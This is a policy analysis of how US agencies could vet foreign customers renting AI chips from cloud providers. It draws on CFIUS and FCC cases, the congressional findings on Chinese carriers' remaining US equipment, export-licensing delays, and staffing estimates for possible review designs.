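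Outsiders with access to the files could also test for consistency directly. The Government Accountability Office might remove the names from 50 old cases and have two teams review them separately. If the teams disagreed on two cases, the criteria would be working well, but if they disagreed on 20, a customer's treatment would depend heavily on which team reviewed the case.

Limiting reversals is harder. A statute could copy CFIUS's safe harbor, so that the government could withdraw an approval only if the customer had lied, broken its conditions, changed owners or become the subject of new intelligence. If approvals lasted for a fixed period, this limit would be less risky for the government than it is at CFIUS, because a mistaken approval would expire with the contract. The government should also be free to approve a customer it once refused, but if the facts haven't changed, the official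 responsible should have to record the reason for the new decision.

Congress could discourage the quiet shelving of cases by setting a deadline. Once the analysts had found an unacceptable risk, the Secretary of Commerce would have 90 days to act on it or send the congressional intelligence committees a signed explanation for not acting. The committees would receive the analysts' findings unchanged, with any trade or diplomatic reasons in a separate document. A president could still let a Chinese developer keep using the chips until after a summit, but committee members from both parties would know about it.

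A statute can't guarantee enforcement, and President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing the TikTok law. A statute also can't easily protect an office from losing its director or budget. But rules in a statute would be harder to undo than an executive order. And if the agencies refused a customer, the cloud provider could point to any specific requirement they had failed to follow.

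## What the reviews have achieved for security

Even a fast and consistent review may do little for security, since the buyers with the most to hide have the most reason not to file. Its effect is hard to measure, partly because much of the evidence is classified and partly because nobody can observe what a blocked buyer would have done.

The law requires CFIUS to evaluate every year whether any country or company has a coordinated strategy to acquire American companies that work on critical technologies. The intelligence agencies do the analysis, but CFIUS left their findings out of its public report for 2025 because it could not give a meaningful summary without revealing classified information.

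### What would count as evidence

Following cases after the decision would reveal more about security than counting blocked deals, since a committee that blocked everything would have the highest count. If a rejected buyer turned out to work for a hostile army, the refusal was probably right. If the buyer got the same technology from a German company six months later, the refusal achieved little. If a company that the agencies had approved passed designs to a foreign government, the review failed.

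The agencies could also estimate how much they miss, though CFIUS publishes no such estimate. Suppose CFIUS staff fully examined a random sample of 200 from the thousands of possible unfiled deals that they spotted but did not investigate in 2025. If two were dangerous, the rate would be 1 percent, or about 30 deals in every 3,000. With so small a sample, the true number could be anywhere from a handful to about 100, but even that range would be more informative than a count of investigations.

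Outsiders can more easily observe how long a risky buyer held a company before the government acted, and whether the buyer obeyed the government's order.

### Purchases the government stopped

CFIUS counts nine presidential decisions on the notices filed from 2016 to 2025, or about one for every 250 notices. It appears to list each decision under the year the notice was filed, so the two it lists for 2025 are probably those on Jupiter Systems and Emcore. The table lists decisions by the date of the order.

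| Date of order | Buyer and target | Time the buyer had owned it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2025 | Nippon Steel, U.S. Steel | None | President Trump allowed the purchase in June 2025 |
| July 8, 2025 | Suirui, Jupiter Systems | About five years | Suirui missed the deadline to sell; a court put Jupiter under a receiver |
| January 2, 2026 | HieFo, chip assets of Emcore | About 20 months | HieFo had until July 1, 2026, to sell, unless CFIUS extended the deadline |

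The order blocking the sale of U.S. Steel can't count as a lasting security gain, because the same buyer now owns the company.

Jupiter is a better test. The American military and operators of critical infrastructure use its equipment to display many data feeds on a wall of screens. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) explains that Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter in 2020 without filing with CFIUS. CFIUS didn't ask for a notice until 2024. It then found that a company on an American list of Chinese military companies indirectly held an interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors.

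President Trump gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter, and CFIUS later extended the deadline. Suirui still owned Jupiter in February 2026, when the Justice Department sued. On May 26 a federal judge transferred control of Jupiter to a receiver while the case continued. Suirui and Jupiter argued that the government could not point to anything Suirui had done to harm national security since the purchase. The judge found that Suirui's continued control was dangerous enough to justify the transfer without such proof.

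The public record doesn't show whether Jupiter's years under Suirui, its Chinese owner, did any damage. If Suirui wanted to study how the military used Jupiter's screens, it had plenty of time to do so, and it would keep that knowledge even after a forced sale.

HieFo had less time. Cleary's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026), a law-firm article, says HieFo bought Emcore's chip business, including a factory, in April 2024. HieFo is a Delaware company, but President Trump found that a Chinese citizen controlled it, according to another law firm's alert, Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026). HieFo paid only $2.92 million, less than a tenth of what Orlin Robotics would pay to rent its 4,000 chips. A cloud review that ignored customers below some dollar amount could miss cases the President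 would consider serious.

Abandoned deals are more common than prohibitions. Companies gave up on ten of the notices they filed in 2025, seven over security and three for commercial reasons. Excluding notices refiled within the year, the filings covered about 170 separate deals, so security objections ended roughly 4 percent of them. CFIUS doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't find out whether the buyers later got the same technology another way.

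The reviews may also discourage buyers from attempting a purchase. Nearly half of the filings that CFIUS assessed in 2025 (166 of 347) concerned American companies that work on critical technologies, compared with about a fifth of the filings by Chinese investors (eight of 38). Chinese buyers may have learned to avoid sensitive companies, but the figures would look much the same if some of them bought such companies without filing, as Suirui did.

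A buyer who gives up on a purchase may also turn to theft. The intelligence agencies told CFIUS that foreign governments are "extremely likely" to use a range of methods to get critical American technologies, and described cyber espionage as a persistent threat.

### Licenses the FCC refused or revoked

The FCC's cases are easier to follow because its orders are public. The best known are those against China Mobile, China Telecom Americas and China Unicom Americas.

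Government objections also kept these carriers out of several undersea cables. In 2018 China Mobile's international arm joined American technology companies in planning a cable to Grover Beach, California. The FCC never approved the landing, and the carrier gave up its share in 2021. China Telecom and China Unicom each planned to own part of a cable between Hong Kong and California, but the group behind it withdrew its application in March 2021, citing the government's concerns about direct links with Hong Kong.

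In July 2026 the FCC turned down a much smaller company, Digitalsystem Technology, a Los Angeles information-technology firm owned by a Chinese national. According to the FCC, the firm applied on March 26, 2024, for permission to provide international telecommunications services. Team Telecom gave notice of a 90-day secondary assessment in December 2025 and recommended a denial on April 2, 2026. The FCC released its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on July 7, more than 27 months after the application.

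Reuters reported that the FCC was worried about Digitalsystem's ownership and its partnerships with China Mobile, China Unicom and the Hong Kong carrier PCCW. The FCC thought China could exploit the company to collect, disrupt or misroute American communications. These concerns are reasons to expect harm but don't show that Digitalsystem had done any. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

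The FCC also used Team Telecom's recommendation as grounds for adding Digitalsystem's international services to its Covered List, which names equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk. Carriers may not spend certain federal subsidies on anything listed. But refusing a license doesn't by itself close a company or end its partnerships, and the larger Chinese carriers had already found other business.

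### What the Chinese carriers kept

The most detailed public evidence of what the reviews missed comes from Congress. In 2024 investigators uncovered Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign in which hackers broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The Select Committee on China held a hearing in March 2025 and then began to investigate what China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom still had in the United States.

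The carriers did not cooperate voluntarily, so the committee subpoenaed them in April 2025. That September, staff from both parties questioned eight employees under oath, including some who worked on engineering, data centers and legal compliance. The staff also studied company contracts, federal records, more than seven years of internet routing data, and scans for internet-connected equipment. Cloudflare, an American internet company, and unnamed experts reviewed parts of the routing analysis, according to Defense One.

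The committee published its findings in August 2026. All three carriers had kept equipment in American data centers.

| American subsidiary | FCC decision | What the committee found |
|---|---|---|
| China Telecom Americas | License revoked in 2021 | 10 points of presence in seven metropolitan areas |
| China Mobile USA | License denied in 2019 | 39 point-of-presence entries in 27 facilities; at least 143 active network assets |
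| China Unicom Americas | License revoked in 2022 | Equipment and connections in roughly 10 data centers |

These counts are not strictly comparable because China Telecom listed its own sites, an employee gave the rough figure for China Unicom, and the 143 China Mobile assets came from a scan. Still, China Mobile seems to have had the most sites, although the FCC never gave it a license.

The Record's *Chinese telcos maintain deep US presence despite Salt Typhoon links* describes how the carriers had moved into services that don't need the license. They carried internet traffic for other companies, ran private business networks and rented out data-center space. China Telecom Americas told the committee it now served only businesses and other carriers. It had 35 active agreements for services involving the United States, and about a quarter of its transmission hardware there still came from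 Huawei, whose equipment the FCC considers a security risk.

The subsidiaries also depended heavily on their parents. One witness called China Mobile USA "basically a sales team", and its headquarters in Hong Kong approved orders for data-center space. At China Telecom Americas, a call center in Shanghai logged customers' technical problems. A compliance official at China Unicom Americas could promise that the subsidiary would obey American law, but not that its parent would.

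This is strong evidence of access, because most of it comes from the companies' own records and employees. The evidence that anyone used that access for spying is much weaker.

### What the routing data can prove

Networks route internet traffic using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each network announces the addresses it can reach. Other networks usually accept these announcements without checking them. If a network in China wrongly announces an American company's addresses, some of the company's traffic may travel through China. Engineers call this a hijack, though a configuration error can cause one.

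The committee counted 108,891 such events from January 2018 through May 2025, in which networks linked to China or Hong Kong announced American addresses without permission. Each lasted at least an hour, and a second source confirmed it. Networks that China Mobile controlled accounted for 4,213 of the events, or about 4 percent. The total is good evidence that American traffic was often at risk of being diverted, but it doesn't show how much traffic was diverted, whether anyone read it, or how many of the events were deliberate. The committee acknowledged that some may have been mistakes.

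The evidence for the link to Salt Typhoon is the committee's data from September 22 to 25, 2024, just before the campaign became public. The data shows the routes, recorded every eight hours, to 58 groups of internet addresses associated with the hackers' servers. China Mobile International's network appeared in those routes at least 192 times. It helped keep the servers reachable, but big carriers pass along traffic for all kinds of customers, usually without knowing what it contains. The figure would be more informative if compared with how often other large carriers appeared in the same routes.

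The committee also described a massive surge in hijacks in September 2024, when it counted 1,305. Its own totals suggest that the increase was real but may not have been exceptional. The average for the whole period was about 1,220 a month, only slightly below the September figure. Many of the events happened in 2018, however, and the average after mid-October of that year was closer to 820 a month. September 2024 was about 60 percent above that lower average.

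A third finding is that the routing announcements of Qihoo 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company under American export restrictions, tended to rise and fall with those of China Telecom Americas in the same days of September. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two networks connect directly, so some correlation would be normal even in ordinary business.

The committee did not claim that China Mobile USA's employees knew about Salt Typhoon or took part in it, and it could not have determined this from the records it had. China Telecom Americas, for example, kept no logs of its own traffic flows, so its staff could not tell whether the parent company had changed a route.

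The three carriers did not answer Defense One's questions. China's embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup*, an article in the legal-technology publication ComplexDiscovery, summarizes a longer rebuttal in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In the rebuttal, Li Yan, of a state-run research institute in Beijing, argued that the committee had not shown that the carriers' connections caused the attacks. Li also said that analyses by Microsoft, the security firm Cisco Talos and a Singapore regulator had found no evidence that hackers used Chinese carriers' infrastructure to reach their targets.

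Li's objection about causation is fair, and the committee's own caveats support it, but it doesn't affect the finding that the carriers kept their equipment. If the FCC was right that these carriers were too risky to license, it is hard to see why they could safely run routers in the same data centers as American carriers.

### Where the fault lay

The committee mostly blames the law, because revoking a Section 214 authorization doesn't require a carrier to remove a router or give up a lease.

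The undersea cables support this explanation. The government distrusted the same carriers for similar reasons in both cables and data centers. The carriers lost their cables, which need a license to land in the United States, but kept their sites in data centers, where a company can rent space without a license.

The reviewers also knew about some of the equipment. In its 2022 order against China Unicom Americas, the FCC warned that the company could misroute traffic from any of its 11 American points of presence. In September 2025, a company employee was still describing roughly ten data centers. The agencies had not failed to share what they knew.

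Narrow legal powers can't explain every failure, though. The government had the authority and information to ban the carriers' internet businesses, and the Commerce Department planned the bans, but the administration shelved them. CFIUS could have reviewed Suirui's purchase of Jupiter in 2020 but didn't ask for a filing until 2024, probably because it lacked the information.

Dividing the work may also have made things worse. The FCC handled the carriers' licenses, while Commerce looked into their cloud and internet services, and no single body had to decide whether a carrier should operate in the United States at all. A joint review of each carrier's whole business might have shown sooner that losing a license would only push the carrier into other services, but the reviewers would still have needed the power to act against those services.

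The committee wants Congress to grant some of that power. Team Telecom and the ICTS office could then review data-center leases, internet-traffic contracts and a foreign parent's remote control of American equipment, even when no license is involved. They could also order equipment removed after a license is denied or revoked, and the carrier would have to keep logs until the equipment was gone.

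The FCC is trying to close some of the gaps itself. In May 2026 it proposed to deny companies on its Covered List the blanket permission most domestic carriers get automatically, according to Wiley's newsletter *Wireless Roundup (July 2026)* (2026). FDD's *New Congressional Investigation Alleges Banned Chinese Firms Never Left Domestic Networks* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says disputes over the FCC's legal authority and a lack of money to replace equipment have held back the agency's efforts.

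The FCC aimed its November vote on phone numbers at illegal robocalls, and China's commerce ministry said the move had no factual basis, according to The Straits Times' *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access* (2026). The FCC was still restricting the same companies more than seven years after it refused China Mobile a license.

Removing equipment late is also expensive. A federal program pays American carriers to replace hardware from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The FCC approved cost estimates of about $4.98 billion, but Congress provided only $1.9 billion at first and did not authorize borrowing for the rest until December 2024. By June 2026, carriers had certified the work complete for 53 of 126 high-priority applications, according to ComplexDiscovery. Ending a cloud rental would cost far less, because the provider already owns the chips and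 can rent them to another customer.

### Other routes to the same chips

A refused cloud customer would have at least as many alternatives as the Chinese carriers did. If the agencies refused Orlin Robotics' order, its founder could set up another company in Singapore and place the same order with another provider. A refusal would therefore have to cover the founder and any company the founder controlled, and other providers would need to know about it.

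The founder could also use an intermediary, as a Hong Kong hosting company called CloudRadium did. China Mobile bought data-center space and network connections on behalf of CloudRadium, whose infrastructure had repeatedly turned up in malicious cyber activity. A China Mobile witness said American suppliers were often unwilling to sign contracts directly with new or unvetted customers. In May 2025, six years after the FCC refused China Mobile a license, CloudRadium signed one four-year contract for $480,000.

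China Unicom Americas sometimes didn't know whom it was serving. Its parent could order servers and connections in the United States for customers in China without naming them, and a compliance official testified, "I do not ask the third-party's name". The official thought the parent was responsible for making sure those customers complied with American law. A cloud provider could likewise say that its resellers are responsible for their customers' compliance.

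A customer could also get around a refusal by buying a different service. If the rules covered only rented servers, Orlin could buy its own chips in the United States and rent space for them in a Texas data center, much as the carriers did with their routers. It could also use the managed platforms that the Senate's remote-access bill leaves out. Rules that covered any arrangement giving a customer control of enough computing power would be harder to avoid than a list of services.

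Renting from foreign providers is the hardest way of avoiding review to prevent. Marc Rogers, a telecommunications security expert, told Defense One that if only one country takes a strong position, "China will just maneuver around them." The November 2026 BIS rule applies to some foreign data centers, but it might not cover a company like Orlin. If the agencies refused Orlin in Texas, it could move its training run to Malaysia, where they would have less chance of monitoring it.

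Refusing a customer can still be worthwhile if the customer's alternatives are slower or more expensive. A developer that has to split its work among several small providers may finish months later, and one that uses a shell company risks losing access to its chips halfway through a training run. How much this matters depends on how many refused customers find another way in. The agencies could partly measure this if providers compared payment details, log-in locations and contact information to find refused customers returning under new names.

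The agencies could also test the system directly, which is much easier with cloud accounts than with mergers. They might create 50 fictitious companies with hidden Chinese owners, have each one try to rent 1,000 chips, and count how many passed the review. If 20 did, the review would be missing about 40 percent of customers who used those disguises. Real adversaries might use better disguises, so the agencies would have to keep changing the test.

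## Possible forms of shared review for foreign cloud customers

The government could organize the vetting of foreign cloud customers in at least five ways. One is export licensing, which already applies to chips sent to foreign data centers. Another is general rules written by one agency, such as those Commerce proposed for cloud providers in 2024. The other three are hypothetical arrangements, drawn for comparison from parts of CFIUS, Team Telecom and a BIS program that approves trusted buyers in advance.

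| Arrangement | Who files | Who decides | Wait for an answer | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee decides on each large customer (hypothetical) | Provider | The committee, or the President if it deadlocks | 45 to 90 days, longer after a refiling | New statute, or an order under the emergency-powers act |
| A committee advises one regulator (hypothetical) | Provider, for a permit | The regulator | 120 to 210 days | A new permit requirement |
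| One agency writes general rules (proposed in 2024) | Nobody, for most customers | Commerce | None for most customers | Executive Order 13984 for identity checks and bans |
| A committee approves providers (hypothetical) | Provider, every few years | The committee for providers; providers for customers | Months for a provider, days for a customer | New for American data centers |
| Agencies review export licenses (existing) | Exporter or data-center operator | Commerce, subject to appeals by other departments | 90-day limit; average of 62 days in 2025 | Export Control Reform Act abroad; new statute for American data centers |

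The waits for the first two are the legal limits at CFIUS and Team Telecom. Congress could set shorter ones for cloud customers.

### How agencies share export licensing

The rules for sharing export license decisions date from December 1995, when Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), gave the Departments of State, Defense and Energy the right to review any license application submitted to Commerce. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had the same right until it merged into the State Department in 1999. Each department can tell Commerce which types of application it doesn't want to review.

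A company files with BIS, which has nine days to check the application and send it to the other departments. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If a department sends no recommendation in time, Commerce can treat it as having no objection.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its members come from all four departments, but its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, decides alone. A department that objects to the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of department heads, and finally to the President. The assistant secretaries and the department heads each decide by majority vote.

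| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| The other departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| The Operating Committee's chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals | 5 | 58 |
| The assistant secretaries vote | 11 | 69 |
| A department on the losing side appeals | 5 | 74 |
| The department heads vote | 11 | 85 |
| A department on the losing side appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

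The steps add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving a case or sending it to the President. A case that nobody disputes should need only the first 39 days. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal and the head of the department must sign the next, which should discourage departments from fighting over minor cases.

The review period pauses while the applicant answers questions, while officials check the buyer's identity and reliability, and while the State Department seeks assurances from a foreign government about how the buyer will use the goods. The order sets no deadline for the foreign government's reply, so an application can be delayed for a long time.

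Suppose an exporter wants to send chips to a Malaysian data center for Orlin Robotics. Defense recommends denial, while Commerce and State would approve the license with conditions. The Operating Committee's chair would probably side with Commerce, and Defense could appeal to the assistant secretaries. If Energy joined Defense, the vote would be two to two, and the 1995 order, which was written for five voting agencies, has no rule for breaking a tie. Justice and Treasury have no guaranteed vote, although Justice might hold the best evidence about past smuggling and Treasury helped write the November 2026 rule on remote access.

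License conditions already cover some cloud customers. Under BIS's January 2026 policy for chip exports to China, the company receiving the chips must verify its own customers and keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. If that company rents out the chips, the exporter must also name the intended remote users in certain countries, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' alert *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The company also may not transfer model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) trained on the chips to any user the license doesn't name unless BIS agrees, according to Baker McKenzie's alert *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

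These are close to the terms a cloud review would need, though the last one is very hard to enforce once a customer has downloaded its model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also inspects few buyers in advance. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* lists 1,840 checks on how buyers used controlled goods, but only 54 took place before shipment, roughly one for every 560 applications. Checking after delivery makes some sense for a machine that stays in a factory for 20 years, but Orlin could finish its training run and leave before an inspector arrived.

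Companies can get around export licensing by hiding the real buyer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. A customer can also rent computing power in the United States, where BIS has little authority over such rentals. Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that a sale to a company operating in the United States isn't an export even if the company has a foreign parent.

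### Recent waits for licenses

BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, roughly 88 times the number of filings at CFIUS. Applications took 62 days on average. BIS calls this expeditious because it is well under 90 days and close to the 2024 average of 60, despite a 43-day government shutdown.

Critics instead compare it with the 2023 average of 38 days. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to the Commerce Department losing about 20 percent of its staff. BIS slowed down even though it had fewer applications than in fiscal 2023, when it handled nearly 38,000, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

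The official average covers only applications that BIS has finished, so it excludes pending ones, some of which may be very old. In a survey in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 56 percent of companies said that licenses comparable to their pending ones used to take one to three months.

Chip exporters seem to wait longer than others. Licenses to send chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data cited by Transport Topics. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey from early 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that 56 percent of respondents reported average waits of more than 180 days. Companies that sold mainly to China reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the rest. But only 31 companies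 gave substantive answers, and CSIS reached them through trade associations that want faster licensing, so companies with bad experiences may be overrepresented.

The surveys suggest that BIS itself is more responsible for the delays than the number of departments involved. Several companies told CSIS that their China applications seemed to be waiting at the final stage for guidance from BIS's leaders. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 30 percent of respondents thought BIS largely kept to its procedures and timelines, while 47 percent thought other export-control agencies did. These applicants are frustrated and can't see most of what happens inside the government, but their opinions are a reason to doubt that taking away the other departments' votes would make licensing much faster.

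Auditors also found that BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016, although its workload had grown significantly, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). Giving BIS thousands of cloud customers to vet without more staff would probably lengthen the wait for everyone else.

### A committee that decides on customers

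In one form of shared review, a provider would file with a committee like CFIUS whenever a foreign customer asked for more than a set amount of computing power. The committee's members would share intelligence, discuss the case and approve the customer, refuse it or attach conditions. They could tailor the conditions to the customer, for example by capping its chip-hours and naming the engineers who may log in.

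This is the best arrangement for hard cases, because every department with relevant evidence has a vote. But it creates too much work for easy ones, since nine agencies would have to review a Danish drug company before it could rent 1,000 chips. The committee could reduce that work by letting one agency approve a customer unless another objected within, say, three days. It would also need majority voting, as at Team Telecom, to keep most disputes from reaching the President.

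A customer could avoid the committee by splitting its order, using a reseller or renting abroad. The committee would be better than a single agency at recognizing a refused customer that returned under a new name, but only if providers filed the new order.

### A committee that advises a regulator

Under a system modeled on Team Telecom, a provider would need a permit to serve a large foreign customer, and the security agencies would advise the regulator that issues it. That regulator could be the FCC or BIS. The House Select Committee on China wants to expand the FCC's authority over Chinese companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Wants More FCC Oversight of Chinese Firms* (2026), but the FCC has little experience with AI chips. BIS would be a more sensible choice, and the process would then look much like export licensing with a larger role for Justice and Homeland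 Security.

The main benefit is a clear record, because the committee would have to put its advice in writing and the regulator would have to explain why it followed or rejected that advice. The regulator could write the conditions into the permit and revoke it if the provider or customer broke them. If the regulator were independent of the President, as the FCC traditionally has been, trade negotiations might also have less influence on its decisions.

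The arrangement has two layers, though, and Team Telecom has the longest deadlines of the three existing bodies. Customers could also look for services that don't need a permit, as the Chinese carriers did, unless Congress defined the permit broadly.

### General rules from one agency

Commerce's 2024 proposal is the closest published design for this arrangement, and the government already runs a similar system for personal data. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) prohibits or restricts deals that would give countries such as China and Russia access to large amounts of Americans' data. Its thresholds include genetic data on more than 100 Americans and financial data on more than 10,000. Some deals above the thresholds can go ahead if the company follows security requirements from an agency in the Department of Homeland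 Security.

If the agencies write a rule together, they share their expertise once instead of in every case, and companies can work out for themselves whether a deal is legal. A rule for cloud customers might ban large rentals to companies with ties to certain militaries, require an audit for customers with substantial ownership from countries of concern, and let everyone else start at once. Commerce would need to decide only on exemptions and unclear cases.

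The rule's weakness is that a hostile customer can read it too and arrange its ownership to stay just outside it. The November rule might not cover Orlin, for example. Commerce could issue an order against such a company, but it would first have to notice the company.

A general rule can also be suspended for everyone at once. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by others on its restricted lists. Less than two months later BIS suspended the rule until November 2026 because of trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law-firm alert. If a committee had refused 200 customers one by one, it would be harder to reverse all 200 decisions in a day, though a determined president could probably still do so.

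### Approving providers

In this arrangement, the agencies would review and approve a cloud provider's system for vetting customers, and the provider would then do the vetting. The closest precedent is BIS's validated end-user program, under which approved buyers can receive certain controlled goods without a license for each shipment. The interagency End-User Review Committee, which also manages the Entity List, must vote unanimously to approve a buyer but can remove one by majority vote.

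The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the program to data centers in 2024. In January 2025 its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, went further and offered trusted companies approval to install chips in many countries. Companies with the broadest approval could have kept no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside a group of close allies. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the administration has nevertheless attached many of the same security and customer-verification requirements to deals with individual countries.

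A cloud provider might apply to the committee every three years and describe how it identifies who owns its customers, supervises resellers and watches for split orders. The committee could test these claims with fictitious customers before voting. The provider as a whole would then have to meet conditions such as keeping log-in records for five years, reporting suspicious orders within a day and paying for an annual audit.

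The provider would still lack intelligence about its customers, so it could send the agencies the names of each large customer and its owners. The agencies would have two working days to object, and most customers would get an answer within the week. The agencies would not have to tell the provider why they objected, which would protect their sources but make the objection hard for the customer to challenge.

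Dishonest customers would look for the approved provider with the laxest staff. A provider that earns $35 million from an order like Orlin's has a strong reason to accept a doubtful explanation, so it must believe that it could lose its approval. The largest companies might doubt this, because officials would be reluctant to suspend Amazon's approval, for example, if thousands of harmless foreign customers would have to move at once. Small providers would have to spend more per customer on vetting, because a vetting department costs much the same whether it checks 20 customers or 2,000.

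BIS could impose this system on foreign data centers through the conditions on chip licenses. For American data centers, the government would need new authority to stop an unapproved provider from serving large foreign customers.

### How many cases the agencies could handle

Nobody has published a count of the foreign customers who would need a review, so any estimate of the work has to cover a wide range. The calculation below uses these assumptions:

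- Each customer needs one review a year.
- The first check takes 20 hours of staff time across all the agencies.
- One customer in five needs a full assessment, which takes another 200 hours.
- A quarter of the full assessments end in a mitigation agreement that lasts a year.
- An officer spends 1,500 hours a year on reviews, or monitors 15 agreements, and two agencies share each agreement.

For 1,000 customers, the reviews would take:

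1,000 × 20 + 200 × 200 = 60,000 hours

60,000 ÷ 1,500 = 40 officers

| Customers a year | Compared with CFIUS's 347 filings in 2025 | Full assessments | Officers for reviews | New agreements | Officers for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 times | 20 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 times | 200 | 40 | 50 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 29 times | 2,000 | 400 | 500 | 67 |

With 100 customers, a committee like CFIUS could discuss every difficult case in person. With 1,000, it would receive four cases each working day, which it could handle if junior staff settled most of them. If each review took 62 days, the 2025 average for export licenses, about 170 of those 1,000 customers would be waiting at any time, or about 1,700 if there were 10,000 customers. About one in 250 CFIUS notices has ended in a presidential decision. If the committee sent the President the same share of its full assessments,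 the President would have to decide eight cloud cases a year.

The staffing figures may be too low. Treasury alone had 122 positions for CFIUS in fiscal 2024, or about one for every three filings the committee received in 2025. If vetting a cloud customer took as much work as vetting an investor, the lead agency would need about 350 people for 1,000 customers. But a cloud rental is simpler than a merger, and the first check could often be a database search.

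BIS is the only one of these agencies that already handles thousands of cases. Ten thousand cloud customers would increase its license applications by about a third. General rules would need the fewest officials. In its fiscal 2025 budget request, the ICTS office asked for only seven new positions and about $3.3 million to start requiring reports on foreign AI training, according to *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. The office expected the cost to grow as the work became more complex.

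### What a threshold would change

A compute threshold reduces the caseload by leaving out smaller customers. Suppose 10,000 foreign customers a year rent more than 3 million TPP, and that each doubling of the threshold halves the number of customers above it. The effect would be large:

| Threshold in TPP | Approximate number of H100s | Customers to review | Officers for reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
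| 3,000,000 | 190 | 10,000 | 400 |
| 12,000,000 | 760 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 1,100 | 45 |
| 300,000,000 | 19,000 | 100 | 4 |

The second row is the limit in the November 2026 rule. The third comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, whose small-order exemption would have let exporters send any one buyer up to that much computing power per calendar year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025).

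The highest threshold would make review easy but miss a lot, including Orlin's order of about 63 million TPP. Tan describes two real deals in Asia. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and the Chinese company Tencent arranged to use 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion. Tencent's rental comes to 540 million TPP, and INF Tech's comes to about 83 million if its chips perform like B200s. A threshold of 300 million would have caught only Tencent's.

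Two thresholds would work better than one. Suppose 10 percent of customers have owners in countries of concern. The agencies could review those customers above 12 million TPP and everyone else above 300 million:

2,500 × 10% + 100 × 90% = 340 customers

That is almost the same as CFIUS's caseload, but the cases would be harder on average. If every customer with such owners needed a full assessment, the 340 reviews would still take about 40 officers. This approach also depends on the provider finding the owners. A customer that hid them successfully would get the higher threshold and probably no review.

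Advance clearance has a different effect. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 customers are companies with simple ownership and no warning signs, and the agencies clear them for three years at a time. Once the system had settled down, the number of reviews would fall by 40 percent:

600 ÷ 3 + 400 = 600 reviews a year

Advance clearance would reduce the number of officers only from 40 to 35, because 200 customers would still need full assessments. It would help harmless customers much more than it would help the agencies.

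### Published proposals

Most published proposals would put BIS in charge of cloud access without creating a new committee. The Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's authority, and IAPS wants the Senate to widen the bill's coverage but keep BIS in charge. The House Select Committee on China came closer to proposing joint review when it recommended expanding the powers of Team Telecom and the ICTS office, but it was mainly concerned with Chinese carriers' infrastructure, not foreign companies that rent chips.

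Tan suggests starting with strict identity checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates and auditing customers who pass a compute threshold. BIS could then examine license applications only for clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. This would combine general rules with individual licensing and keep the caseload small. It would also leave out companies like INF Tech, whose chips Tan thinks were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one.

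Supporters of cloud controls argue that it makes little sense to stop a Chinese company from buying a chip and then let it rent the same chip. Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored the House bill, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in export controls. Tan thinks Congress should deal with foreign and American data centers together, because restricting only one would push Chinese customers toward the other. Six months later, BIS restricted only foreign data centers.

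Freshfields, a law firm, gave the bill a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. In a law-firm article, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) advises cloud companies to expect more identity checks and more paperwork for each transaction.

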